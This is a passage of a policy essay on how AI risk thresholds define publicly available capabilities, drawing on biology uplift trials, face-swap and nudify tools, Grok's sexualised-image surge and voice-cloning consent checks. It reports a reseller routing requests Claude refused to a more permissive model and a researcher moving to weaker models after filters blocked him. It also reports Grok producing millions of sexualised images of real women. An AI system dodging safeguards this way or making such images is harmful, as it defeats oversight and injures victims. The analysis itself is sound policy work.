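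Evidence from actual use points to a different group, working scientists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which they used its models for biological research that could support weapons development, though Anthropic doesn't assert that they intended harm. One reseller served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic offers no service. When Claude would have refused a request, the reseller's software sent it to a more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

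In another of these cases, the filters did block a researcher's high-risk work on the stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using two of Anthropic's weakest. Anthropic estimates that those models gave mainly clerical help. Blocked users can turn to whatever else is available, so a filter's value depends on how much worse that alternative is.

These are selected cases from one company, so they can't show how many novices try. But they do illustrate that most people who already have a laboratory are not novices.

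### What this means for thresholds that name a novice

The studies define "novice" differently. Most of Active Site's participants were undergraduates, half of them from biological fields. Many would count as novices under OpenAI's threshold, which applies to novices with a basic relevant technical background. Reflection's 20 participants wouldn't, and neither would the English and film graduates in Zhang and colleagues' study. A company could truthfully report that novices scored zero with its model without having tested anyone who fits its threshold's definition.

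What a threshold counts also matters. If it refers to novices who *create* a biological threat, the Active Site result is reassuring, because AI didn't increase the number of people who completed the core tasks. But people with AI got further, and the trial stopped after eight weeks. Someone with no deadline who has reached the second-last step is closer to succeeding than someone stuck at the first. A threshold that counts only finished products would give no warning of this progress until people began to finish.

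High scores on written tests shouldn't be taken as proof that a model is dangerous. They show that the model has the knowledge, and Zhang and colleagues show that novices can extract a good deal of it, but neither finding measures what share of novices would succeed in a laboratory. Written studies are most useful for ruling out danger, because a model that can't help people on paper is unlikely to help them in a laboratory. Leading models now do help people on paper, so these studies can no longer rule out danger from them.

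Novices may be the wrong group to watch. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Two trials offer some support for this. In a written trial that OpenAI ran in 2024, access to GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although even their best plans were not fully workable.

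In the Active Site trial, prior biology experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped people grow cells, but all the participants had so little experience that a difference would have been hard to see. A laboratory trial with trained biologists would be far more informative. METR expects such studies to be substantially harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define. So researchers know most about novices partly because novices are easier to study, and a company that relies only on novice trials could miss the group that gains most.

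### Whether the 2025 results still hold

AI has changed a great deal since Active Site's trial ended in August 2025. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to METR, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. Their results apply to the models of that summer, and there are good reasons to expect more uplift from those of late 2026.

The best evidence for this is the reanalysis of the participants' conversations. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 give more accurate advice on laboratory work than those of mid-2025, including on the choice of materials and methods, where many participants had gone wrong. If bad advice held people back at that stage, better advice should help more of them get past it. Users have probably also become better at working with AI, and can now hand over whole tasks that participants in 2025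 had to break into questions.

Anthropic has changed its assessment for similar reasons. Its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It says the evidence is no longer certain for its current models, and it has put stricter biology filters on them.

However, nothing released since 2025 gives a novice a laboratory, materials or practice. The Reflection trial is also weak evidence that a model's higher test scores do not automatically improve beginners' results. Both of its models scored about twice as high as the median expert on questions about work with human pathogens, yet 17 of 20 participants earned no marks. But participants had only five hours, and Beam's refusals may have lowered some scores.

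A repeat of the trial today would most likely show a clear gain on the tasks where the old models gave bad advice and a smaller gain where people mainly needed practice. No one knows whether that would raise the completion rate from 5% to 10% or to 40%. The original trial did measure how novices perform without AI, which experts had disagreed about, and a repeat could use that figure as a baseline.

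Repeating an uplift trial is slow and expensive. The first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while companies typically plan to release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it. METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using faster tests in between. If a trial then finds more uplift than expected, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model already in use, but only if it still hosts the model. Once the weights are public, the company can no longer do this, so the trial would have to come before release.

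## Cost, time and equipment limits, tested on face-swap tools

A threshold defined by what a novice can do specifies the user's skill but usually not their budget, time or equipment. Another definition sets those limits and counts a capability as public if a person can get it for less than a certain sum, within a certain number of hours, on ordinary equipment. "Anyone with a consumer computer and an afternoon" is an informal version.

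Unlike tests based on publication or deployment, a limit on cost, time and equipment can reflect changes after release, such as a new company selling cheap access to a published model.

Face-swapping is a useful test because people have had tools for it since 2017. A face-swap program puts one person's face on another's body in a photo or video. Related "nudify" tools alter a photo of a clothed person to make them look naked. People use both to make non-consensual intimate images, which are sexual images of real people who haven't agreed to them. An abuser needs almost nothing beyond the tool to do this harm, whereas someone making a virus also needs a laboratory.

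### What a limit has to specify

A cost limit can apply to the first result or to the average cost per result. Suppose a graphics card costs $2,500 and each image made with it costs 10 cents in electricity, while a website charges $1 an image. The card becomes cheaper overall only after about 2,800 images, so a person targeting one victim would use the website. If the limit is $100 for the first image, only the website qualifies. If the limit is $100 per image, averaged over everything the person makes, the card also qualifies once they have made 26 images.

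Whoever sets the limit also has to state what equipment the person already owns, because a gamer who has the graphics card spends almost nothing extra. The term "consumer computer" is too vague for this, since the most expensive gaming card is a consumer product that most consumers don't have.

Setup causes the same problem for time limits. If someone needs ten hours to install and learn the software, then 15 minutes for each project, their first project will exceed a one-afternoon limit but later ones will fall well within it.

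A limit should also specify how good the result has to be, and the right standard depends on the harm. A fraudster who swaps faces on a video call has to convince an employee that the boss is asking for a transfer, and the software has to keep up with a live conversation. Ding and Suresh (2025) point out in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that intimate images still damage people's health, reputations and relationships when viewers can tell they are fake, or even when a label says so. A program can therefore be good enough for sexual abuse years before it is good enough for fraud, and a limit that counts only realistic results would be reached too late to address the abuse.

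### Custom models of real people

The best-known figures on cost come from *Deepfakes on Demand* by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025). They searched Civitai, a site where people share image models, and found 34,439 model variants tagged as depicting a celebrity. Users had downloaded these about 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. To make a variant, someone trains a general image model further on photos of one person, usually by adding a small extra file. Anyone who downloads it can then generate new pictures of that person from a written description.

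Hawkins and colleagues also labelled by hand a smaller set of 2,083 variants of two popular model families. The variants were shared on Civitai or Hugging Face and built to depict real people, and 96% of them targeted women. It is harder to tell how many of the variants were used for sexual images. On Civitai, 14.5% of the celebrity variants had the tag "sexy" and only 0.2% had "nude", but the site banned suggestive pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags.

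According to the study, making a variant takes as few as 20 photos, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and 15 minutes. These figures come from uploaders' descriptions, online guides and a video tutorial. The researchers didn't time anyone, and the 15 minutes probably don't include collecting the photos or installing the software, so the figures are best read as what a prepared person can do under good conditions.

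Most users never had to meet these requirements. Only 2,804 people had uploaded the celebrity variants, one of whom was responsible for 975, and each variant had an average of 433 downloads. The people who downloaded them needed a computer that could run the result, but someone else had already done the training. For a famous victim, then, a limit based on the cost of making a variant understates access. For a classmate or colleague there is usually no ready-made variant, so the abuser has to train one or find a tool that works from a single photo. (A few of the variants did depict people who were barely famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.)

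Civitai removed models of real people in May 2025. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examines a long-running thread on the anonymous forum 4chan where people make and share such images, and reports that mentions of tools and files rose briefly that July and August. Guides linked from the thread led to 156 variants depicting 141 female celebrities, which people now passed around by file-sharing. The ban reduced access for casual users by making variants harder to find, but anyone who knew where to ask could still get the files.

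### Apps and websites

Packaged services remove nearly all of this work. Ding and Suresh count nearly 200 nudify programs that let people with no technical skill produce an image within minutes just by uploading a photo.

Many of these services sell credits, and some give free credits to users who recruit others. On six Reddit forums, Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned a commercial nudify app, and two thirds of them contained a referral link. The app mentioned most often until October 2025 changed its terms that month so that it could cancel rewards and remove credits. Mentions then fell sharply, and most of the rest were complaints about lost credits. For a cost limit, the list price can therefore overstate what users spend, because some earn credits by advertising.

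The services are convenient partly because they use the same suppliers as ordinary online shops. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an audit of 85 nudify sites, in which Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and Google provided sign-on for 53. Suppliers can also remove access, as when Mr. DeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes with more than 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. The closure made the tools less convenient to use but left them available, because it did not affect software already on members' computers.

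### Whether price or packaging mattered more

Face-swap code was free years before the surge in abuse, so the price of software can't have been the main barrier. The 4chan thread suggests that many people who wanted images either couldn't follow free guides or didn't want to make the effort. Over 165 days its users posted 17,702 requests for images, even though each new thread linked to such guides. By Medeiros and colleagues' count, only 62 of these requests, or 0.4%, got a reply containing an image or a tool. The true share may be higher, because the researchers' software missed some replies and people may have answered in private.

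Teaching seems to help people past this barrier. Among the few users who posted under a name, 71 began sharing their own images after first taking part in other ways, and 40 of those 71 had been in contact with someone who taught newcomers before they began sharing. The teaching may not have caused this, since keen beginners are also the most likely to ask for help.

However, better and cheaper technology apparently let people who already had the skill make more celebrity variants. Uploads of these variants to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when a new open-weight image model came out that gave better results and was cheap to adapt, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Nobody had launched a new app that would explain the increase.

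The cases in schools suggest that packaging the tools as apps brought in everyone else, since teenagers who use an app don't have to train models on expensive graphics cards. Medeiros and colleagues cite reports from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023 of students using nudify tools to make sexual images of classmates, with at least 600 identified victims. These are only the reported cases, so the real number is certainly higher. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of another 4chan board, describes a shift towards victims who aren't celebrities, and argues that researchers have overlooked it because images of private people spread less and attract little public attention.

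Cost still matters indirectly. A company can offer free edits to millions of people only if each edit costs it very little, so a fall in computing costs may have no visible effect on misuse until somebody builds a service that relies on it. I think packaging the tools as services explains more of the rise in misuse than lower prices do, but the two have usually happened together, and none of these studies can cleanly separate their effects.

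### Grok's payment gate

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, comes closer to separating them. It has an account on the social network X, where users can publicly ask it to alter a photo. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain that making and spreading a fake used to take four steps: finding a tool, uploading a photo of the victim, generating the image in private and posting it elsewhere. With Grok on X, one public request does all of this.

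xAI introduced Grok's image editing in December 2025, and Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the image features on X were at first free, with daily limits. On 31 December Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. In the nine days before that, Grok's account had posted 311,762 images. In the next nine it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They estimate that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. Separately, a researcher counted about 6,700 sexualised or nudifying images an hour over one day, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported. TechSpot put the other leading sites at 79 an hour combined.

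The timing of the surge in Grok images suggests that publicity and imitation caused most of it, since the price of an image did not fall on 31 December. Some growth would have come anyway because the editing feature was new. In the simple model of added misuse, the number of people attempting misuse rose sharply while the share with access was already high. A cost limit would have classed the capability as public before the surge, when a warning could still have helped. A threshold based on the number of users or images might have done so only afterwards.

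On 8 or 9 January, X began to require a paid subscription for image requests to Grok's account. Belanger (2026), in *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing*, gives the price as $8. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. But as Belanger's title indicates, people could still edit images on X without paying, and Grok's separate app stayed open to everyone. Some of the apparent drop may therefore reflect people moving to private routes, where outsiders can't count the images. The paywall still reduced one part of the harm, because Grok had been posting the pictures in public, where the victims and anyone else could see them.

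About five days later, X blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. The available figures from before and after these changes measure different things.

| Period | Restrictions on X | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 to 30 December | Daily limits | All images Grok posted | 311,762 |
| 31 December to 8 January | Daily limits, with payment starting at the end | All images Grok posted | More than 4.4 million |
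| 1 to 7 January | Daily limits | Sexualised images of women (Conger and colleagues) | At least 41% of images |
| 29 December to 8 January | Daily limits, with payment starting at the end | Sexualised images of anyone (Center for Countering Digital Hate) | About 65% of images |
| 19 February to 27 March | Payment, and the block on revealing edits | Sexualised images of real people that a user explicitly requested (Fontana and colleagues) | 2.94% to 3.05% of conversations with an image |

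The difference between 65% and 3% of images doesn't measure how much the restrictions reduced abuse, because the two figures count different things. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the Center's figure doesn't separate altered photos of real people from pictures made only from text. Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request and checked every case by hand. Their figures also date from after both restrictions took effect and the craze had faded. The payment gate was the only new restriction for about five days, so these later figures can't show what it achieved alone.

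Fontana and colleagues still found 1,526 confirmed cases by 839 users. Nine of those users accounted for a fifth of the cases, or about 34 each, in a sample that covers only some of Grok's conversations. A subscription fee does little to stop such persistent users, because someone who makes 100 images for $8 pays 8 cents for each. It should deter impulsive users more, since someone who wants a single image as a cruel joke pays the full $8 for it. The concentration of cases among a few users fits this, though the same few may have been just as active before the fee.

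Under a $100 limit, the gate would not have changed Grok's classification, because free and $8 are both well below $100. Yet the number of images fell. For impulsive harm, the step from nothing to $8 may matter more than the step from $8 to $100. For a group willing to spend months and thousands of dollars on a biological weapon, neither step matters much. A cost limit therefore has to be based on the budgets of the people likely to attempt the harm, and no single amount will suit every threshold.

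### Falling costs and home hardware

Any fixed sum also buys more AI performance each year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this with two functions. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) computing operations, and training with those operations gives a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Better chips raise *f*ₕ and better algorithms raise *f*ₐ, so performance for a given investment, *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), rises over time.

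This lowers the investment needed to reach any given performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. It also gives every investor better performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. The largest developers benefit too and keep spending more, so they tend to reach new capabilities first. A small group may get a dangerous capability a few years after the leaders, when the leaders have something better that could help with defence. For instance, a leading developer can use its stronger model to find software flaws before hackers can exploit them with weaker models.

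Leading developers' advantage shrinks when a task has a ceiling, beyond which better performance no longer makes a model more useful. Fake photos may be close to that ceiling. The research group Epoch AI reported in December 2026 that American adults correctly identify AI images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, close to chance, compared with 71% for early models from the company Midjourney. Someone who wants to deceive people with a still image therefore gains little from a better model. The ceiling is lower for sexual abuse, since crude fakes also do harm. A leading developer's better model is also little use as a defence against sexual fakes. It might help to detect a fake, which would stop a fraud but wouldn't undo a victim's humiliation.

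Pilz and colleagues model the cost of training, at first assuming that people can use only models they train themselves. They then relax this assumption, because people can avoid the training cost by using a hosted model or published weights. For most misuse, the price of using a model is therefore more relevant. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on language-model benchmarks has dropped by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. If that continued, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost $100 in two to three years. A cost limit rightly covers more capabilities as they get cheaper, because more people can use them. But a government that wants time to prepare should also track what now costs $1,000 or $10,000.

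Limits on equipment change in the same way. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming card, costing less than $2,500, could run language models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed no newer estimate for home hardware in late 2026. Epoch AI warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to do well on particular benchmarks. This lag is a better guide to what one person can do at home than the gap between closed models and published models of any size, since many published models are too big for a home computer.

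Models that run on a laptop can become much more capable with little improvement in the hardware. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the best open-weight model that could run on a top-priced laptop with 128 GB of memory scored 10 on one general index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. A 2024 rule about what "runs on a laptop" would therefore cover much more capable models two years later, even if the rule and the laptop stayed the same.

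### Under $100 and one day

Whether a tool falls within a limit of "under $100 and one day", including setup and learning, depends on who is using it. The table applies this limit to three overlapping generations of tools, for the task of making one recognisable fake intimate image of a particular private person. The results are judgements based on the evidence above, since nobody has run a timed trial.

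| Tools | Skilled user who owns a good graphics card | Beginner with an ordinary laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Face-swap code, from 2017 | Probably within the limit | Probably outside it |
| Custom image models, from 2022 | Within the limit | Outside it if they have to buy a card, uncertain if they rent one |
| Apps and hosted services | Within the limit | Within the limit |

A skilled user could probably make face swaps within the cost, time and equipment limits from the first generation of tools, so by that standard the capability became public around 2017 and nothing important has changed since. For beginners, it clearly became public only when someone packaged the tools for easy use. The cases in schools and the surge on X fit the later date much better.

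Custom models are harder to classify. A beginner who has to buy a $2,500 graphics card is far over the limit, but the guides on 4chan included instructions for training on rented cards. At an illustrative rate of $1 an hour, renting a card for a full day costs $24, so the classification depends on whether a beginner can learn the process in a day. Some probably can, especially with a patient teacher. A chatbot that answers questions about the setup could help in the same way, so a general language model might bring an old image tool within the limit without any change to the tool.

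Hosted services are easy to afford, but paying for one doesn't guarantee the result. After the January block, a subscriber could pay $8 for Grok and still have a request refused. A cost limit should therefore count the price of a completed image, including failed attempts and the time spent getting around a filter. If a filter lets through one request in ten and each request costs 50 cents, a completed image costs $5 on average, still well within the limit.

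The skilled user's column is still useful because a few skilled makers can supply a large audience. At the peak of its popularity in 2023, Mr. DeepFakes hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people, according to research cited by Conger and colleagues. A regulator worried about abuse in schools should use the beginner's column. But for a weapon that could kill thousands, one capable person may be enough, so a regulator who waited until beginners came within the limit would act much too late.

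## Identity and consent checks, tested on voice cloning

Defining public access by a limit on cost, time and equipment means assuming that anyone who can afford a tool and get it working is allowed to use it. But many services also ask users who they are, or whether they have permission for what they plan to do. People often call all of these requirements "verification", although ticking a box is very different from showing a passport.

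Voice cloning is a useful test because companies that sell nearly the same product apply very different checks. A cloning program uses a recording of someone speaking to read any text aloud in that person's voice. Criminals can use it to pose as a relative in trouble or as a company's boss. The person whose voice is copied is often not the user, so a service can check the user, the speaker or both.

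### Six checks

Email sign-ups, payment cards and identity documents are checks on the user. Two other checks cover the consent of the speaker, the person whose voice is to be cloned. The user may tick a box stating that the speaker has agreed, or the speaker may read a set sentence aloud so that software can compare that voice with the sample to be cloned. In vetting, someone at the company asks what the customer wants the tool for and decides whether to allow it.

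The table shows what each check can be expected to do when it works as intended.

| Check | Whom it stops | Whom it delays | Whom it only makes traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email sign-up | Almost nobody | Everyone, by a minute or two | People who use their everyday address |
| Payment card | People who have no card or won't pay | Impulsive users | The cardholder |
| Ticked consent box | People who hadn't realised they needed permission | Nobody | Nobody, though a false statement may count against the user later |
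| Recorded consent phrase | People who have recordings of the speaker but not the speaker's help | Users with permission, until the speaker is available | Nobody, unless the service also knows who the user is |
| Verified identity document | People who have no accepted document or won't show it | Everyone else | Everyone who passes |
| Vetting of the purpose | People without a believable legitimate project | Legitimate customers, perhaps by weeks | The approved organisation and its staff |

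Traceability doesn't limit what a user can do, so in the simple model of added misuse it leaves the share of people with access unchanged. It may reduce the number who try, since some people won't commit a crime under their own name. It also lets a company ban an abuser and gives the police a lead, but these benefits come only after the first offence, and they are small if the offender lives where nobody will prosecute.

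### What Consumer Reports found

In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which assessed Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. The researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio, according to IT Brew (2025). ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only required them to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice.

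The other two companies had technical barriers. Descript required a recorded consent statement, and Resemble AI required live audio instead of an uploaded file. The researchers easily got past Resemble AI's barrier, so NBC Miami counts five services with weak safeguards, while Consumer Reports counts four with no real barrier. NBC Miami calls Descript's check somewhat effective, but IT Brew reports that users could easily bypass it.

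Services with a good consent check didn't always have a good identity check. Descript, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify asked new customers only for a name and an email address, according to Claburn, a reporter for The Register. Descript therefore knew very little about its users, although it had the strongest consent check of the six services. ElevenLabs and Resemble AI charged $5 and $1 for a custom voice, so they probably held payment details, but ElevenLabs only required users to tick a box to confirm consent. A threshold that exempts services which "verify their users" would have to specify whether this refers to identity checks or consent checks.

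Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out that the study was small, relied partly on companies' own reports, and did not get answers from all of them. According to Biometric Update, ElevenLabs replied that it already screened customers, used a spoken verification step it calls a voice CAPTCHA, and blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures. But Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* reports that when Proof News tested ElevenLabs in 2024, the $5 plan had a consent box and only the $99 plan had the voice CAPTCHA. Someone cloning a voice on a whim would choose the cheaper plan. Blocking public figures' voices also doesn't protect private individuals, such as a grandchild whose voice a scammer wants to clone.

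Consumer Reports followed up with a petition from more than 75,000 consumers asking the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. The group's *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleges that opening an account requires only an email address, that cloning a voice requires a clip of 5 to 60 seconds and a plan advertised at $19 a month, and that the consent checks are ineffective. The group's testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone deliver a message that had caused a scandal in 2024. These are one side's allegations, but if they are right, Speechify had started charging for cloning, which NBC Miami listed as free at the time of the 2025 assessment, but had not added an effective consent check.

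### The New Hampshire robocall

That message first went out on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Voters received an automated call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, found there were nearly 10,000 calls, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025).

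Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's Democratic rivals, had paid a New Orleans magician named Paul Carpenter $150 to make the recording. Carpenter used ElevenLabs and told reporters that the work took less than 20 minutes and cost $1 (NBC News, *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him*, 2024). The 20 minutes don't include learning the software, because he had already imitated Senator Lindsey Graham for Kramer.

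On 26 January, three days after the vote, ElevenLabs closed the account used to make the recording. Investigators traced the calls to a Texas telemarketing company, but by late February they had named neither Kramer nor Carpenter as a target. The public learned that Carpenter had made the recording because he went to NBC News with his text messages, call logs and payment records. He had been fairly easy to trace, because he had linked his ElevenLabs account to his main email address.

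An identity document would therefore have added little. Carpenter says he believed that Kramer worked for the politicians concerned and that their campaigns had approved the recordings. If so, he could have ticked a consent box honestly. Requiring a consent phrase matched to Biden's voice, or blocking clones of the president, could have stopped him at ElevenLabs. Kramer might then have turned to a less careful company or had a human impressionist read the same script.

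The authorities had a named defendant but struggled to punish him. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer on all charges (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). He had argued that the state's voter suppression law didn't apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. In a civil case, which requires less proof than a criminal one, a federal judge ordered him in November 2025 to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from similar conduct nationwide. Kramer said he would not pay, and he has also refused to pay a $6 million FCC fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, settled with the FCC for $1 million.

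Kramer is also a poor example of someone traceability would deter. According to Fortune (2024), he said he wanted to draw attention to the lack of AI rules and had planned to stay quiet only until after the next primary. But he had also asked Carpenter to delete their emails, so he evidently cared about when he was caught.

### OpenAI's decision to hold back Voice Engine

Two months after the robocall, OpenAI revealed Voice Engine, a model that could clone a voice from a single 15-second sample. The company had developed it in late 2022 and was testing it with a few partners. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) explains that OpenAI would not release the model widely for the time being because it could be misused, especially in an election year. OpenAI also set two conditions for any broad release of such technology: a check that the original speaker is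 knowingly taking part, and a list of prominent people whose voices nobody may clone.

Start-ups were already selling voice cloning, some of them to anyone (Fortune, 2024), so the decision did not make it less public. The decision may still have prevented much casual misuse, because a cloning button in ChatGPT would have reached many people who had never looked for a specialised site. The surge in Grok's sexualised images shows what can happen when a popular service makes misuse easy.

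More than a year later, only a short list of partners could use Voice Engine, according to BGR. In December 2025 OpenAI announced broader access to a product called Custom Voices, but *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) says it was still limited to "eligible customers". OpenAI doesn't say whether the product uses Voice Engine. Each customer must currently go through the sales team and can create at most 20 voices from recordings. The speaker must read a set consent phrase, and the voice must match the sample, according to OpenAI's guide for developers. OpenAI has therefore built the first of its two safeguards without opening the product to everyone. The guide doesn't mention the second, a list of blocked voices.

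The consent phrase may exclude patients who can no longer read it aloud, even though they have the best claim to their own voices. One of OpenAI's examples from 2024 was a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, and whose doctors restored her voice from an old video made for a school project. A company could handle such cases by hand, with a doctor confirming the request, but that takes staff and time.

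xAI now offers much easier access to voice cloning. According to its guide *Custom Voices*, customers in the United States, except in Illinois, can create up to 30 voices for free in the web console. The guide doesn't mention a consent check, though xAI may still require one.

### What a clone needs and whether listeners notice

The amount of audio needed is no longer much of an obstacle. OpenAI asks for at least five seconds of speech and recommends 10 to 60 seconds. xAI has no minimum, but it warns that clips under 30 seconds may lack detail and recommends at least 90. A five-second sample may give a poor copy even if the service accepts it, but one ordinary video posted online often contains enough speech.

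If listeners could reliably recognise voice clones, access to the tools would matter less, because most attempts at fraud would fail. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested this in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, using ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener answered "same" 83% of the time. The figure was 11% for clips of two different real speakers with similar voices, so listeners weren't answering "same" to everything.

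In the other experiment, 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. That accuracy would be of little use on the phone. If one in 100 calls from a familiar voice were a clone, a listener who did as well as those in the experiment would correctly flag about 61 of the 100 clones in 10,000 calls, but would also flag about 3,230 of the 9,900 genuine calls. Fewer than 2% of the flagged calls would be fake, and most people would soon stop trusting their suspicions.

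Real calls differ from the experiment in ways that could make people more or less likely to be fooled. The listeners didn't know the speakers, whereas a grandmother has known her grandson's voice for years. But the listeners knew that some of the voices were fake, and nobody was frightening them. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips more accurately. Most of the clips lasted only seconds, while the Biden message lasted 40 seconds. The three voters who later sued Kramer all realised the call wasn't from Biden, and all voted.

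Newer studies give little reason to rely on listeners. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) also found that people beat chance, but their confidence in their judgements of voices didn't track their accuracy. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* tested cheap clones made from limited audio and found that listeners leaned towards calling them human. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training didn't make listeners better at identifying fake speech, though it changed how their brains responded to it.

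### What the loss figures cover

Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure, according to FTC data cited by the Consumer Federation of America (2026). Its complaint also cites FBI figures showing that reported losses to scammers posing as government officials rose from $394 million in 2023 to almost $798 million in 2025.

Neither total measures voice cloning. Both include scams by text and email, as well as phone calls in which criminals use their own voices. NBC Miami notes that there is little research on how often audio scams use AI, and that the fake family emergency scam is older than the technology. The published totals would be the same whether cloning played a part in 1% of the $3.5 billion ($35 million) or 20% ($700 million). They also can't show whether a stricter check at one company reduced fraud, because a rise in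 text-message scams could offset a fall in cloning.

### The case for checks and the problem of substitutes

The main argument for checks is that they deter people who aren't very determined. A teenager who wants a fake recording of a teacher may give up if the service requires the teacher to read a sentence aloud. Asking for a card or an identity document may put off someone who would have gone ahead anonymously, much as an $8 fee may have deterred some of Grok's impulsive users. Checks also help investigators. If a company can link a recording to a named account, investigators don't have to rely on the person who made it to come forward, as Carpenter did.

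The objection is that the main effect of one company's strict checks is to send abusers to a company with lax ones. Published voice models make this worse, because people who run a model on their own computer don't have to give anyone a name, a card number or proof of consent. Claburn reports that Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, acknowledges that open-source cloning software complicates matters but still thinks it's worth pressing American companies to do better.

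The easiest substitutes in 2025 were other websites, which strengthens Gedye's position. Someone who failed Descript's check could open an account with one of four rivals that only asked users to tick a box. A law could require all these companies to apply the same consent check. Anyone who still wanted to clone a voice without permission would then need to install software or find a service outside the law's reach. As with face-swap tools, having to install software would probably put many people off.

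The effect can be put in a short formula. If a check turns away a share *s* of would-be misusers, and a share *r* of those people get an equally good clone elsewhere, the share who still end up with a clone is:

1 − *s* × (1 − *r*)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people want to clone a voice without permission, 900 of them casual and 100 determined, and the check turns away 90% of each group. If only one service has strict checks and its rivals are lax, 80% of the casual people it turns away find another source, as do all of the determined ones. If every hosted service has strict checks, only 10% of the casual people turned away find another source, but 90% of the determined ones still do.

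| Checks in place | Casual people who get a clone | Determined people who get a clone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| One strict service, lax rivals | 738 | 100 | 838 |
| Strict checks at every hosted service | 171 | 91 | 262 |

The check at the first service is equally strict in the second and third rows. Its effect depends on what else is available, so an assessor can't judge the effect by looking at that service alone.

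### When a check should change the verdict

A check should take a capability out of the "public" class only if it greatly reduces how many of the people the threshold is about use the capability for harm, even after counting those who switch to another source. In practice, every comparably good source that those people are able to use must have equally strict checks. If a check only makes users traceable, the capability should still count as public unless there is evidence that the check has greatly reduced the number who try to misuse it.

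By this standard, voice cloning is public in late 2026. OpenAI restricts access to Custom Voices, but this does little to stop someone from cloning a stranger's voice, because they can use another company's service or published software. If every hosted service adopted a working consent phrase, voice cloning might stop being public for the casual users in the table but remain public for an organised fraud gang with someone who can install software. The same tools should then count as public under a threshold for bank fraud but not under one for school harassment. One popular new service without a consent check would make cloning public for casual users again.

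The condition is easier to meet when there are few substitutes. If only one company had a model that could give a certain kind of dangerous help, and it kept the weights secure, its vetting would cover the only source. Whether access counted as public would then depend on how well the vetting worked, and that judgment would need to be reviewed as soon as a second developer matched the model.

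## One model released at several levels of access

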